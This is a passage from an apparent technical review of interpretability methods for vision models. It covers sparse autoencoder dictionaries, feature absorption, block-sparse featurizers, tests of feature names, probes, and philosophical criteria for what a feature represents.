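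*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that this stability is an artefact. In the set-up it examines, both runs start from the same cluster centres, so their dictionaries are identical before training begins. Their agreement at the end shows only that training didn't make them diverge. To count as evidence for real parts, the agreement would have to come from runs with different starting points, which this set-up doesn't test. The objection seems serious to me.

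A real list of parts should be stable, but stability does not show that a list is the right one. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular axes along which activations vary most, gives the same answer on every run, yet *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a method that fails to separate contents.

Dictionaries also leave out part of a model's activations. The 32,000 entries for DINOv2 account for a little over 88% of the variance, and the model's later computations may use the rest. Bağcı and colleagues avoid this loss by splitting each channel into pieces that add up to the original. Hesse and colleagues did the same, but Bağcı and colleagues don't use class labels, and they choose the number of pieces with a clustering algorithm. Like any method that splits single channels, theirs can't bring together content that is spread over many channels.

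### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often has several narrow entries where a smaller one has a single general entry. This is called feature splitting, and it is harmless if "sparrow" and "robin" appear alongside "bird". The sparsity requirement causes feature absorption, in which the narrow entry replaces the general one on some inputs.

Suppose that a model represents "bird" along a direction b and what distinguishes sparrows from other birds along a perpendicular direction s, so that a sparrow gives b + s. A dictionary with entries b and s needs two active entries for a sparrow. A dictionary with b and the diagonal direction (b + s)/√2 needs only one, with a coefficient of √2, and also reconstructs the vector exactly. Training under a tight limit on active entries therefore favours the diagonal, even though the model built the vector from b and s. The "bird" entry is then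 active for other birds but inactive for sparrows, so a researcher who examines it finds a bird detector with an unexplained gap.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) measured how far this disturbs the relation between general and specific entries in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* They trained six kinds of sparse autoencoder on whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2 and on patch-level activations from Gemma-4, a language model that accepts images. For most of the six kinds, they linked a general "parent" entry to a specific "child" if the parent was usually active when the child was. They then checked on another 500,000 images whether the pairs behaved as a hierarchy should.

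With the plain TopK version on CLIP, about a third of the entries fit into the hierarchy, which was shallow, with only 80 of 2,120 entries at the third level or deeper. The groupings often made sense. But when a parent and child were both active, their strengths were largely inconsistent, and the parent tended to be weaker when the child was stronger. Grandien and colleagues call this "soft" absorption because the parent weakens but stays active.

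Several designs are meant to prevent absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders nest small dictionaries, or small limits on active entries, inside larger ones, so that a few general entries have to reconstruct the model's activations reasonably well by themselves. The version with nested limits did best, with 1,147 of its 3,341 linked entries at the third level or deeper, though soft absorption remained. H-SAE builds the hierarchy into the architecture. Its parent and child entries were active together as intended, but the children were no more specific than their parents.

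Matching-pursuit autoencoders use a different encoder, which picks the best-fitting entry, subtracts its contribution, and then picks the entry that best fits what is left. In the plane with three directions, repeating this brings the coefficients for red and square from ½ up towards 1, which the one-step encoder can't do. On CLIP, however, the hierarchy was empty, partly because of how Grandien and colleagues draw links. Once the procedure has subtracted "sparrow", little of "bird" is left, so the two are seldom active together. Another way of drawing links did produce a hierarchy, but it was close to random in meaning.

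The patterns were similar across the three vision encoders, which suggests that the problem comes from the autoencoders and not from the models. However, one of the odder groupings seems to reflect something true about the model that a person sorting pictures would not have guessed. In a dictionary for CLIP, an entry for "pool" had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards as its children. These look very different, but CLIP learned from captions, in which they share a word.

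### Regions instead of directions

The objections so far concern the search for directions, but Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest that directions may be the wrong thing to look for. Their dictionary doesn't have the geometry that the linear hypothesis predicts. Many entries form clusters of similar directions, and some pairs, such as the entries for white and black shirts, point in almost exactly opposite directions. Three entries are active across the entire dataset and indicate whether a token lies on the left, on the right or at the bottom. The dictionary's entries are also spread over many channels and are only slightly more concentrated than random directions.

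This matters for the ambiguity in the worked example. A standard theorem guarantees that a decomposition with k active entries is the only one of that size if no two entries overlap by more than 1/(2k − 1). For k = 8 the limit is about 0.07, and nearly opposite entries overlap by almost 1. The decomposition could still be unique for most tokens, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The geometry of a dictionary also doesn't directly reveal the geometry of the model. Fel, Wang and colleagues note that activations vary much more along some directions than others, and that an autoencoder will put more entries along those directions.

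The *Minkowski representation hypothesis* is a proposed alternative to the linear hypothesis. It describes activations using landmark points called archetypes, sorted into groups that might cover animals, colours and textures. An activation is the sum of one point from each of a few groups, where each point is a weighted average of that group's archetypes, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A token on a rabbit's back might combine a point near "rabbit", a point near "brown" and a point near "fluffy". The linear hypothesis sets no limit on movement along the "rabbit" direction, whereas under the Minkowski hypothesis the most rabbit-like activation is at the archetype itself, and pushing beyond it leaves the range of activations the model produces.

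Part of the case for the hypothesis comes from how attention works. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the heads' outputs together. The result is a sum of averages, which is the form the hypothesis requires. But the vectors that a head averages come from the image being processed, so this argument supports archetypes specific to each image, not a fixed "rabbit" archetype that recurs across images. The argument also doesn't cover what earlier layers and the small network after attention contribute to a token.

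The empirical evidence is suggestive at best, and Fel, Wang and colleagues call it preliminary. They found that straight lines between DINOv2 tokens quickly left the region where real tokens lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. They also rebuilt an image's tokens from only 10 archetypes with less error than the sparse autoencoder, but they fitted those archetypes to that one image, whereas the autoencoder used the same dictionary for all images.

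If the hypothesis is true, activations from one layer aren't enough to determine the parts. For example, one can make a regular hexagon by adding every point of a triangle to every point of the same triangle turned upside down, or by adding three line segments. The first method uses two groups of three archetypes, and the second uses three groups of two. Someone who sees only the hexagon can't tell whether the model has two attributes with three values each or three attributes with two. Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest looking at attention weights and earlier layers, where the separate terms may still be visible.

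### Contents that form a curve

Some attributes vary continuously, and hue is also circular. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study what a sparse autoencoder does when a model stores such an attribute along a curve or curved surface, which they call a manifold. In their version of the equation, an activation is a sum of a few points, each from a different manifold. The linear hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray.

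The earlier plane with three directions could represent a circle of hues, with red, green and blue 120 degrees apart. The vector with coefficients (1, 1, 0) is yellow, halfway between red and green. The dictionary represents it with two active features, red and green, although the model has stored one hue. A second run might instead produce a dictionary of yellow, cyan and magenta. That dictionary would reconstruct the circle just as well, but each of its entries would have a cosine similarity of only ½ with the nearest entry in the first.

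Bhalla and colleagues attribute the instability of dictionaries to different runs covering the same shape with different but equally good sets of directions. If they are right, the runs don't contradict each other, which supports sparse autoencoders in one respect, but the individual dictionary entries are not the model's parts.

An autoencoder can cover a manifold in two ways. It *captures* the manifold if the same small group of entries is active for every point and spans the space the manifold lies in. It *tiles* the manifold if different entries respond to different stretches. In synthetic data made from 48 known manifolds, capture worked best when k was close to 4, the number of manifolds in each sample. With larger k, many redundant entries became active for each point, which is called dilution. Dilution also occurred with five kinds of autoencoder on real activations, but those activations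 came from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, not a vision model.

### Blocks of directions

If an attribute needs two or three dimensions, a dictionary could have entries of that size. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, introduced *block-sparse featurizers*, in which each entry is a block of b directions that spans a small subspace. The equation becomes

x = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G,

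where D_g is now a set of b directions and z_g a list of b coefficients. The selection step compares blocks by the length of z_g and keeps the k longest. All the coefficients in a selected block can vary freely, and all the others are zero. With b = 1, this is close to an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

The length of z_g measures how strongly a block's content is present, and the position of z_g within the block shows which version of the content it is. For the circle of hues, the length would be the strength of the colour and the angle would be the hue, so yellow would be one active block at 60 degrees. The separate coefficients have no meaning of their own. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains that rotating the axes inside a block changes the coefficients but not the subspace, the length or the reconstruction.

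On synthetic sums of known manifolds, the best-matching block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each manifold's contribution, while the best-matching entry of a TopK autoencoder recovered about 53%. The data came from the equation the method assumes, so this shows that the method works when its assumption is true. For real activations from DINOv3, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues compared how many bits each method needs to describe a vector to a given accuracy. Identifying which 8 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 64 bits, while identifying which 24 of 3,000 single directions are active takes about 198. But blocks also include coefficients that may not be needed, which adds bits. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Even when blocks had room for 16 dimensions, they used about three on average.

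They also returned to the curve detectors of InceptionV1. Each channel responds to a narrow range of orientations, whereas one block stayed active for all orientations and represented them as a closed loop. This fits the earlier finding that a single curve channel doesn't fully specify a curve. But the network applies its nonlinearity to each channel separately, and Cammarata and colleagues traced the computation from channel to channel. The channels may therefore better describe how the layer computes, even if the block may better describe what it represents, so the result doesn't show that the block is the real part and the channels are fragments of it.

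A search for blocks that follow lighting in DINOv3 used renderings of twelve 3D models under a moving sun. The length of one block followed the brightness of the sunlight on the object at every height of the sun, and another block followed the amount of cast shadow. Both were active for all twelve models. The blocks were chosen for how well they matched the lighting, so some of the fit is due to selection, but a match that holds for both a cow and a teapot is less likely to be due to chance.

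Blocks reduce splitting but don't eliminate it. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, built a synthetic test with 128 features, half of them straight and half curved. The best-matching block recovered 77% of a feature's variance on average, compared with 36% for a sparse autoencoder's best entry. Grouping the autoencoder's entries after training raised its score to as much as 65%, though it helped less when features tended to occur together. Blocks were fairly consistent across ten runs with different seeds, but some features still split across two blocks, even when there were as many blocks as features. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete for a feature raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. In DINOv3 and CLIP, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features were split among several blocks, and they had to remove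 quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

The opposite failure also occurred in the synthetic test. A three-dimensional block has room for three unrelated straight features, and some blocks represented all three. Such a block is as polysemantic as the channel that responds to dogs and mazes. Blocks of mixed sizes should prevent this, but every attempt to train them failed.

The equation behind the blocks also assumes that each active manifold contributes one point. This is plausible for a patch token on a single surface. But if an image contains a red object and a green one, their contributions to the hue block of a summary vector would add up to the same point that a single yellow object would give.

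## Testing what a feature means

Researchers usually name a channel, dictionary entry or block after the images that activate it most strongly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* holds that such a name should approximate the function that maps an image to the feature's activation, so that people can use the name to predict which images activate the feature. Some popular tests measure only how easy a feature is to name, but a feature that is easy to name can still have the wrong name.

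### Names that fit the top images

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives an example with six photographs: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A feature is active for the dogs and the cat, so the right name for it is "pet".

| Name | Share of active images that fit the name | Share of images fitting the name that activate the feature | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
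| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" and "pet" both fit all the active images, so someone who sees only those images can't tell that "animal" is too broad. The second share, the fraction of images fitting the name that are active, is perfect even for names that are too narrow. IoU, the overlap score that Bau and colleagues used, is perfect only for "pet". The F1 score also combines the two shares, as twice their product divided by their sum.

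A common check on a name is to show people the most activating images and ask whether the name fits. This measures only the first share. The paper tested 18 such measures by corrupting correct labels in two ways. Deleting half of the labels at random imitates a name that is too narrow, and adding false ones imitates a name that is too broad. A usable measure's score should fall in both cases. Only five measures passed: IoU, F1, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Passing is only a minimum requirement for a good measure.

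### Synthesising a picture of a feature

Feature visualization can also work without a dataset, by optimizing the pixels of an image. Let a(x) be the feature's activation on image x. Starting from random noise, repeat the step

x ← x + η∇ₓ[a(x) − λR(x)].

The gradient ∇ₓ gives the direction in which to change the pixels, η is the step size, and λR(x) is a penalty on images that look unnatural. The network's weights stay fixed. Without constraints, the result is often noise that activates the feature strongly but means nothing to a person. *DORA* (2022) describes how the standard version, from 2017, avoids this. The 2017 version adjusts the image's spatial frequencies instead of individual pixels, and it shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step. It also penalises differences between neighbouring pixels.

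A synthetic picture can separate things that always occur together in photographs. If a feature's top images all show dogs on grass, a synthetic picture that contains only ears suggests that the grass doesn't matter. But the picture also depends on the constraints used to generate it. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, warns that stronger constraints make it harder to tell whether a visible pattern comes from the network or from the constraints. The picture also shows only one peak of the function, so it reveals little about moderate activations.

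Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant images. They built units that meet this description. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts, and train a classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that occur during optimization. With a large constant k, define

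B = max(0, D − kE), C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C.

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A responds to feathers. During visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and the optimization produces a donut. Geirhos and colleagues used this circuit to give every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 the visualization of a different unit. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method needs no classifier, because synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do. It adds a component that has no effect when activation is within the normal range for photographs, but determines the unit's output above that range. In one ResNet-50 layer, this made the synthetic images for all 512 channels look almost the same without changing the model's accuracy.

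Both methods require tampering with the network, so they show only that a picture can mislead. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined ordinary networks. At each layer, they compared how similarly a network processes two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph and a synthetic picture of the same class. The network processed the synthetic pictures largely along different paths from the photographs. They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

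That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the finding. A line drawing of a cat may also activate a network differently from a photograph, but a viewer could still correctly learn from it that a unit is about cats. Geirhos and colleagues also prove that visualization can be guaranteed reliable only for networks we already know a lot about. For any other network, researchers have to test whether the pictures help people predict what a unit does.

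### Asking people to predict activations

In 2020, Borowski and colleagues introduced a test in which participants saw the images that activated a channel most and least, then chose which of two new images also activated it strongly. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used the test on nine models, with 80 features from each. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) reports that synthetic images consistently helped participants less than natural images in these studies.

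The 2023 experiments cost about $12,000, so Klindt and colleagues tried replacing the participants with a measure of perceptual similarity between images. This measure predicted people's choices moderately well for the early layers of ResNet-50, scoring up to 0.71, where guessing would score 0.5.

The choice between two images is a flawed test because participants can score above chance without seeing the most activating images. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) showed this by replacing those images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the feature. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. Participants could still use the least activating images. If these all show corn, the feature is probably not a corn detector, so the new image without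 corn is the better guess.

Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 above its own, which reverses the ranking. But the usual correction for guessing, which divides each gain by the largest gain possible above the baseline, puts them practically level, at 57.5% (23/40) for ResNet-50 and 56.9% (26.4/46.4) for ViT-B/32. The control therefore shows that the original three-point lead is not good evidence that ResNet-50 is more interpretable, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable either.

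### Where is the feature, and what is it?

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. They trained sparse autoencoders on the patch tokens of six vision transformers, with 38 active entries per token. They then took one ImageNet photograph from each of 559 broad categories and selected the three features that mattered most for classifying it, which gave nearly 6,000 features in total. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

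For each feature, participants saw a synthetic picture, nine of the images that activated it most, and heatmaps of where in those images the feature was active. In the "where" task, they clicked where they expected the feature in a new image. A click at the heatmap's average value scored 50, one at the lowest possible value scored 0, and one at the highest scored 100. In the "what" task, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

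Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity between a description and crops of the nine top images, measured with CLIP. Unrelated descriptions average 0.19, and scores range from about 0.13 to 0.35. Agreement is the similarity between different participants' descriptions, measured with a language model that turns sentences into vectors.

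| Model | "Where" score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The supervised ViT-B beat all four newer models of its size on the "where" score, plausibility and agreement. Its lead on the "where" task depends partly on RISE, the method used to make the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC, ViT-B fell to 73.8 and DINOv2 to 64.9, which narrowed the gap between them from 15 points to 9. ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 fell from 6.4 points to 1.4, and the smaller supervised model dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The weak results for DINOv2 and SigLIP are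 therefore more robust than the general ranking of supervised models above newer ones.

On this scale, random clicks average 50 only if half of the heatmap lies below its mean. If a feature is active in one small spot and 80% of the map lies below the mean, random clicks average 35. This puts models with compact features at a slight disadvantage, so it is unlikely to explain the supervised models' lead. A bigger worry is that participants may score well by clicking on the main object without understanding the feature, because many features that matter for classification are probably located there. Supervised models may also benefit because features were selected by their importance for human-defined categories, which these models were trained on.

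Models whose features are active in small, confined regions scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for the "where" task. DINOv3, whose training keeps patch tokens distinct, scored much higher than DINOv2. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance, and call the two largely orthogonal. The correlations with classification and segmentation accuracy were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, but with only six models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. More capable models may still have features that are harder to interpret.

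### Easy to name and wrongly named

Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 came last on the "where" task and on agreement, and second to last on plausibility. It would have ranked first if researchers had asked only whether the features were easy to understand. Colin and colleagues also give examples of single features that participants named confidently but inaccurately.

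Interpretability ratings are common. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) had people rate features as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. They rated 640 visualizations per layer without knowing which showed single channels and which showed dictionary entries. Both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the dictionary entries more interpretable at every layer. This is good evidence that dictionaries make features easier to name, but the raters didn't have to use a feature's name to predict anything.

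One first-layer feature in that study responds to L-shaped corners, but only when they line up with the grid of patches. It stays inactive when the same corner is split across several patches. Its top images include none of these split corners, so anyone who looked at them would call the feature a corner detector and wrongly expect it to respond to many other corners.

Checking plausibility or agreement wouldn't reveal the mistake either. A plausible description only has to fit the top images, all of which show corners, and several people can agree on a wrong name. The "where" task comes closer because it requires a prediction about a new image, but people predict only where the feature is active, not whether it is. Someone who mistakes the "pet" feature for an "animal" feature will still click on the dog. To catch that error, a test has to include animals that aren't pets, such as bears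 and flamingos.

### Comparing features with labels

If annotators have labelled every image in a collection, researchers can also check a feature's name against images where the feature is inactive. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used two such collections. CUB contains bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. They trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries on the class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2.

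Their method looks for up to three entries that together reproduce the labels for an attribute:

1. Treat an entry as on if its coefficient is above zero, and as off otherwise.
2. Pick the entry that best matches the images labelled with the attribute.
3. Remove the labelled images it covers, and pick the entry that best matches those that remain.
4. Predict the attribute wherever at least one of the chosen entries is on. Stop when another entry no longer improves the F1 score.

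It makes sense to allow several entries per attribute because dictionaries often split one concept among several entries. But a larger dictionary is more likely to match an attribute by chance, and even an untrained autoencoder scores higher as its dictionary grows. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained autoencoder's score.

The match between a label and an entry is only a correlation. For the COCO label "sports ball", the four images that most activated the matched entry were all tennis-related, and one had no visible ball. The entry seems to track tennis, and images of tennis often include a ball.

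To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird or to remove one kind of object from a scene. After checking the results, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. If an edit replaces a solid breast pattern with a spotted one, the entries for "spotted" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off. Their score is

Δ_add − Δ_rem,

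where Δ_add is the average change for the added attribute and Δ_rem the average change for the removed one. Each change is +1 for switching on, −1 for switching off and 0 for no change. Perfect responses would give 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where the edits only remove things. A tennis entry that stays on after the ball disappears contributes nothing.

The edit score dropped to nearly zero for untrained autoencoders and random activations, as it should. The match with the labels also fell clearly. A popular "monosemanticity" score, which measures the similarity among images that activate an entry, barely differed between trained and untrained autoencoders.

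Dictionaries that matched labels well did not always respond well to edits. With TopK autoencoders on CLIP's bird images, the label match improved up to 2,048 entries, while the edit score peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. For the scenes, the correlation between the two scores was near zero when several entries could share an attribute, and negative when each attribute had only one. Researchers who choose a dictionary by its label match could therefore pick one whose entries mostly follow things that accompany the attribute.

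Entries for attributes that an edit was supposed to leave unchanged still switched on or off in 12% of cases for the scenes and 21% for the birds. The rate for birds is high for a test that depends on changing only one thing, although Klotz and colleagues call these rates low. Faulty images may account for some of the switches, since annotators in a blind recheck rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic check.

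Labels also limit which contents researchers can find. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao et al., 2025) reports a feature for ship masts, which the part annotations didn't include, and one for the blaze on a dog's face, which was finer than the annotated parts. Its alternative, which needs no labels, uses DINOv2 to measure how much more similar the image regions behind a feature's activations are than random regions would be. This score doesn't name what the regions have in common, and it relies on another vision model that is itself hard to interpret.

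### Automated naming and scoring

A dictionary may have thousands of entries, so it is tempting to leave the naming to a language model. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a method for doing this from research on language models:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on a vision model's patch tokens.
2. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and have a captioning model describe each cell.
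3. Take ten images that strongly activate a feature. Give a language model the captions for five of them, along with the feature's activation in each cell, and ask what activates the feature.
4. Give a language model this explanation and the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in each cell.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

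With the fourth step, the procedure tests the name itself and not just how easily a name comes to mind. Chiaburu and colleagues applied it to three kinds of autoencoder, three vision models and three image collections. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, accounting for 89% to 99% of the variance, but the average prediction score for each combination ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. They conclude that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee interpretability.

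The conclusion is surely right, but most of the autoencoders in this experiment were hardly sparse. Each dictionary had 12,288 entries, of which about half were active at a time in the standard version and about 20% (some 2,450) in the TopK version. The tokens have only 384 or 768 channels, so reconstructing them from thousands of active entries is easy and is weak evidence that the entries are the model's parts. Only the matching-pursuit version, with at most 100 active entries, resembles the dictionaries that researchers usually interpret. Its scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.43.

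The other measures of quality didn't agree with the prediction score or, mostly, with each other. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations were in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. On DINOv2's last layer, for example, whether the dictionary made the model more interpretable depends on the measure. Dictionary entries did better than single channels on the prediction score (0.35 versus 0.28) but slightly worse on the monosemanticity score (0.050 versus 0.060).

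A low prediction score is ambiguous because the captions lose visual detail. If a feature follows a subtle texture that the captions omit, the language model can't predict it, even if a person could. The captions do carry some information, since shuffling them lowered the score from 0.35 to about zero. A high score isn't conclusive either. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* lists the mixture of top and random images among the practices that fail its tests. If a feature responds only to dachshunds and the language model labels it "dog", five random images will seldom include another breed that would reveal the error.

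Chiaburu and colleagues compared the automated scores with people's scores in a small study of two features, "branches" and "water". After they excluded vague or missing answers, 16 participants remained. Across the 14 usable images, the language model's scores and the participants' scores correlated at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The language model did better than the average participant on both features. But the study covered only two features, both easy to name, and calculated the correlation across images, so it can't show whether the method ranks hundreds of features as people would.

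### What a probe can show

All these methods start from a feature and look for its meaning. A probe starts from a meaning, such as "has wheels", and tests whether one can read it from the activations. A linear probe computes

w·x + b

from an activation vector x and answers yes if the result is positive. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on labelled images and test them on new ones. The weights define a direction, so a successful probe also supplies a candidate feature that already has a name.

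Klotz and colleagues trained such probes on the full class-token vectors as an upper limit for their dictionaries. All the dictionaries scored well below that limit on the bird attributes, so the vectors contain information that the best few entries don't capture. But the probes may rely on species rather than the attributes themselves. Species determines much of a bird's appearance, so a probe that identifies the species could predict throat colour without any information about the throat.

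Some information is present but out of reach of a linear probe. Suppose a model stores colour as r, which is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and shape as s, which is 1 for a square and −1 for a circle. We want to pick out red squares and blue circles from images that each contain one shape. The correct answer is yes at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and no at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, but the product rs is 1 for every yes and −1 for every no. A quadratic probe can use such products, because it computes

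xᵀWx + w·x + b,

where the matrix W contains a weight for each pair of channels. A version that takes two patch tokens instead of one can test for binding.

This extra power makes a probe's success harder to interpret. The model in the example stored colour and shape, and the probe computed the combination. A linear probe on 768 channels has 769 adjustable numbers, and the quadratic terms add 295,296 more. A sufficiently flexible probe could learn to recognise wheels from the raw pixels, so its success would not be evidence about the model.

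One control tests how well the same probe learns a meaningless rule. Researchers toss a coin for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and label all its images yes or no accordingly. The "yes" classes have nothing visual in common, so a probe that does well on new images must have memorised the classes one by one. If the probe scores 95% on "has wheels" and 90% on the coin tosses, memorisation could explain most of the first result, but it would be a poor explanation if the coin-toss score were 55%. A second control runs the probe on an untrained network to show how much of the result comes from training. Researchers can also restrict the probe, for example by allowing W to combine only a few directions.

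A probe that is too simple creates the opposite problem. It can miss information that the activations contain, as MAE's low linear scores suggested.

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. For example, a layer could store "red" and "wheel" along two perpendicular directions, while the next layer's weights ignore the wheel direction. A probe could then detect wheels perfectly even though the wheel direction has no effect on the output. This can easily happen because an image contains a lot of information and a network doesn't have to erase everything it doesn't use.

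Ablation can help show whether the model uses the information. If removing the probe's direction worsens the model's answers about vehicles, the model uses something along that direction, but it may not be the information about wheels, because other information can overlap with the same direction. If nothing changes, the model may have a second copy of the information, or it may read wheels along a different direction than the one the probe found. Steering, which adds the direction to the activations instead of removing it, has similar ambiguities.

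Another difficulty is that a probe learns whatever best predicts the labels in its training images. If nearly all the cows in a collection stand on grass, a probe for "cow" can give weight to the grass and still score well. Testing it on new photographs from the same collection won't reveal this, because the cows in those mostly stand on grass too.

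## When a feature tracks a property of the object and not a correlate

A cow probe that relies on grass will fail on photographs of cows without grass or grass without cows. Such photographs can also test channels, dictionary entries and blocks, but the test needs a definition of success.

### A definition that can be tested

Take four kinds of photograph and three imaginary channels.

| Photograph | Cow channel | Grass channel | Mixed channel |
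|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a meadow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cow on a beach | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Empty meadow | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Empty beach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In an ordinary collection of photographs, all three channels look like cow detectors. Suppose 500 photographs show a cow, 475 of them taken in meadows, and another 500 show no cow, 25 of them taken in meadows. Using the grass channel to detect cows would give the right answer for 950 of the 1,000 photographs. If the collection had equal numbers of photographs with a cow in a meadow, a cow elsewhere, a meadow without a cow, and neither, the same method would be right half the time, no better than guessing.

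Write a(p, c) for a feature's average activation when the property has the value p and the correlate has the value c, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The feature tracks the property, as against that correlate, if it meets two conditions:

- It follows the property while the correlate is fixed: a(1, c) − a(0, c) is large for both values of c.
- It stays put when only the correlate changes: a(p, 1) − a(p, 0) is close to zero for both values of p.

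These differences are 1 and 0 for the cow channel, 0 and 1 for the grass channel, and ½ and ½ for the mixed one, so tracking is a matter of degree. An experiment has to check both conditions, because a channel that is always inactive would pass a test that only changes the background.

The definition names a particular correlate because nobody can test a feature against all of them. A network computes its features from pixels, so a cow can affect a feature only by changing the image, and whatever it changes, such as an outline or a pattern of hide, is itself a correlate of cows. No vision model can tell a cow from a plastic replica that produces the same image. Experiments can therefore rule out only some of the other properties a feature might track, and the support for the claim that it tracks cows depends on which ones they have ruled out.

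### Carrying information, using it and getting it wrong

Philosophers of cognitive science also ask what it takes for an internal state to represent something rather than merely correlate with it. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property, and a test for each. Its examples come from language models, but the criteria also apply to a channel in a vision model.

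The information criterion requires that the activations carry information about the property. Harding measures this as mutual information,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations h are known. A probe's average loss on new data can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a successful probe guarantees a minimum amount of information. In the collection of 1,000 photographs, H(Z) for "cow" is 1 bit. The grass channel leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty and so carries 0.71 bits about cows. It easily passes.

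The use criterion requires the system to use this information to perform its task. Harding's test is an ablation that must reduce what every plausible probe can decode about the property, while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. The output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Ablating "cow", for example, should make the network unsure whether there is a cow. If the network starts to confuse cows with tractors, the ablation has probably damaged something else.

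The grass channel is a problem for this test because setting it to zero removes information about both cows and grass. Harding's remedies include running the test on inputs where one property is present without the other, such as the photographs of cows on beaches. In those photographs the grass channel is already at zero, so removing it changes nothing, and the network can't be using it to recognise the cow.

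The capacity to misrepresent most clearly separates representing a property from correlating with it. Smoke correlates with fire, but smoke without fire doesn't misrepresent anything. Harding requires that an activation could in principle misrepresent the property, and tests for a particular error by correcting it. For example, a network might label a cow on a beach "camel". If pushing the activations towards "cow", and changing nothing else, corrects the label, the original activations misrepresented the animal.

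When a channel that responds to grass is active for an empty meadow, we could say that it correctly represents grass or that it wrongly represents a cow, and the activations are the same either way. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a principled way to choose, using the example of a frog. Certain cells in the frog's retina fire when a little black thing passes, and the frog snaps at it. The correlation between firing and little black things helps explain why this mechanism evolved, but only given that little black things tend to be nutritious flying objects. The correlation between firing and nutritious flying objects explains it directly. Shea takes this "unmediated" correlation to fix the content, so the cells represent food even though they respond to little black things, and they misrepresent a pellet that somebody flicks past.

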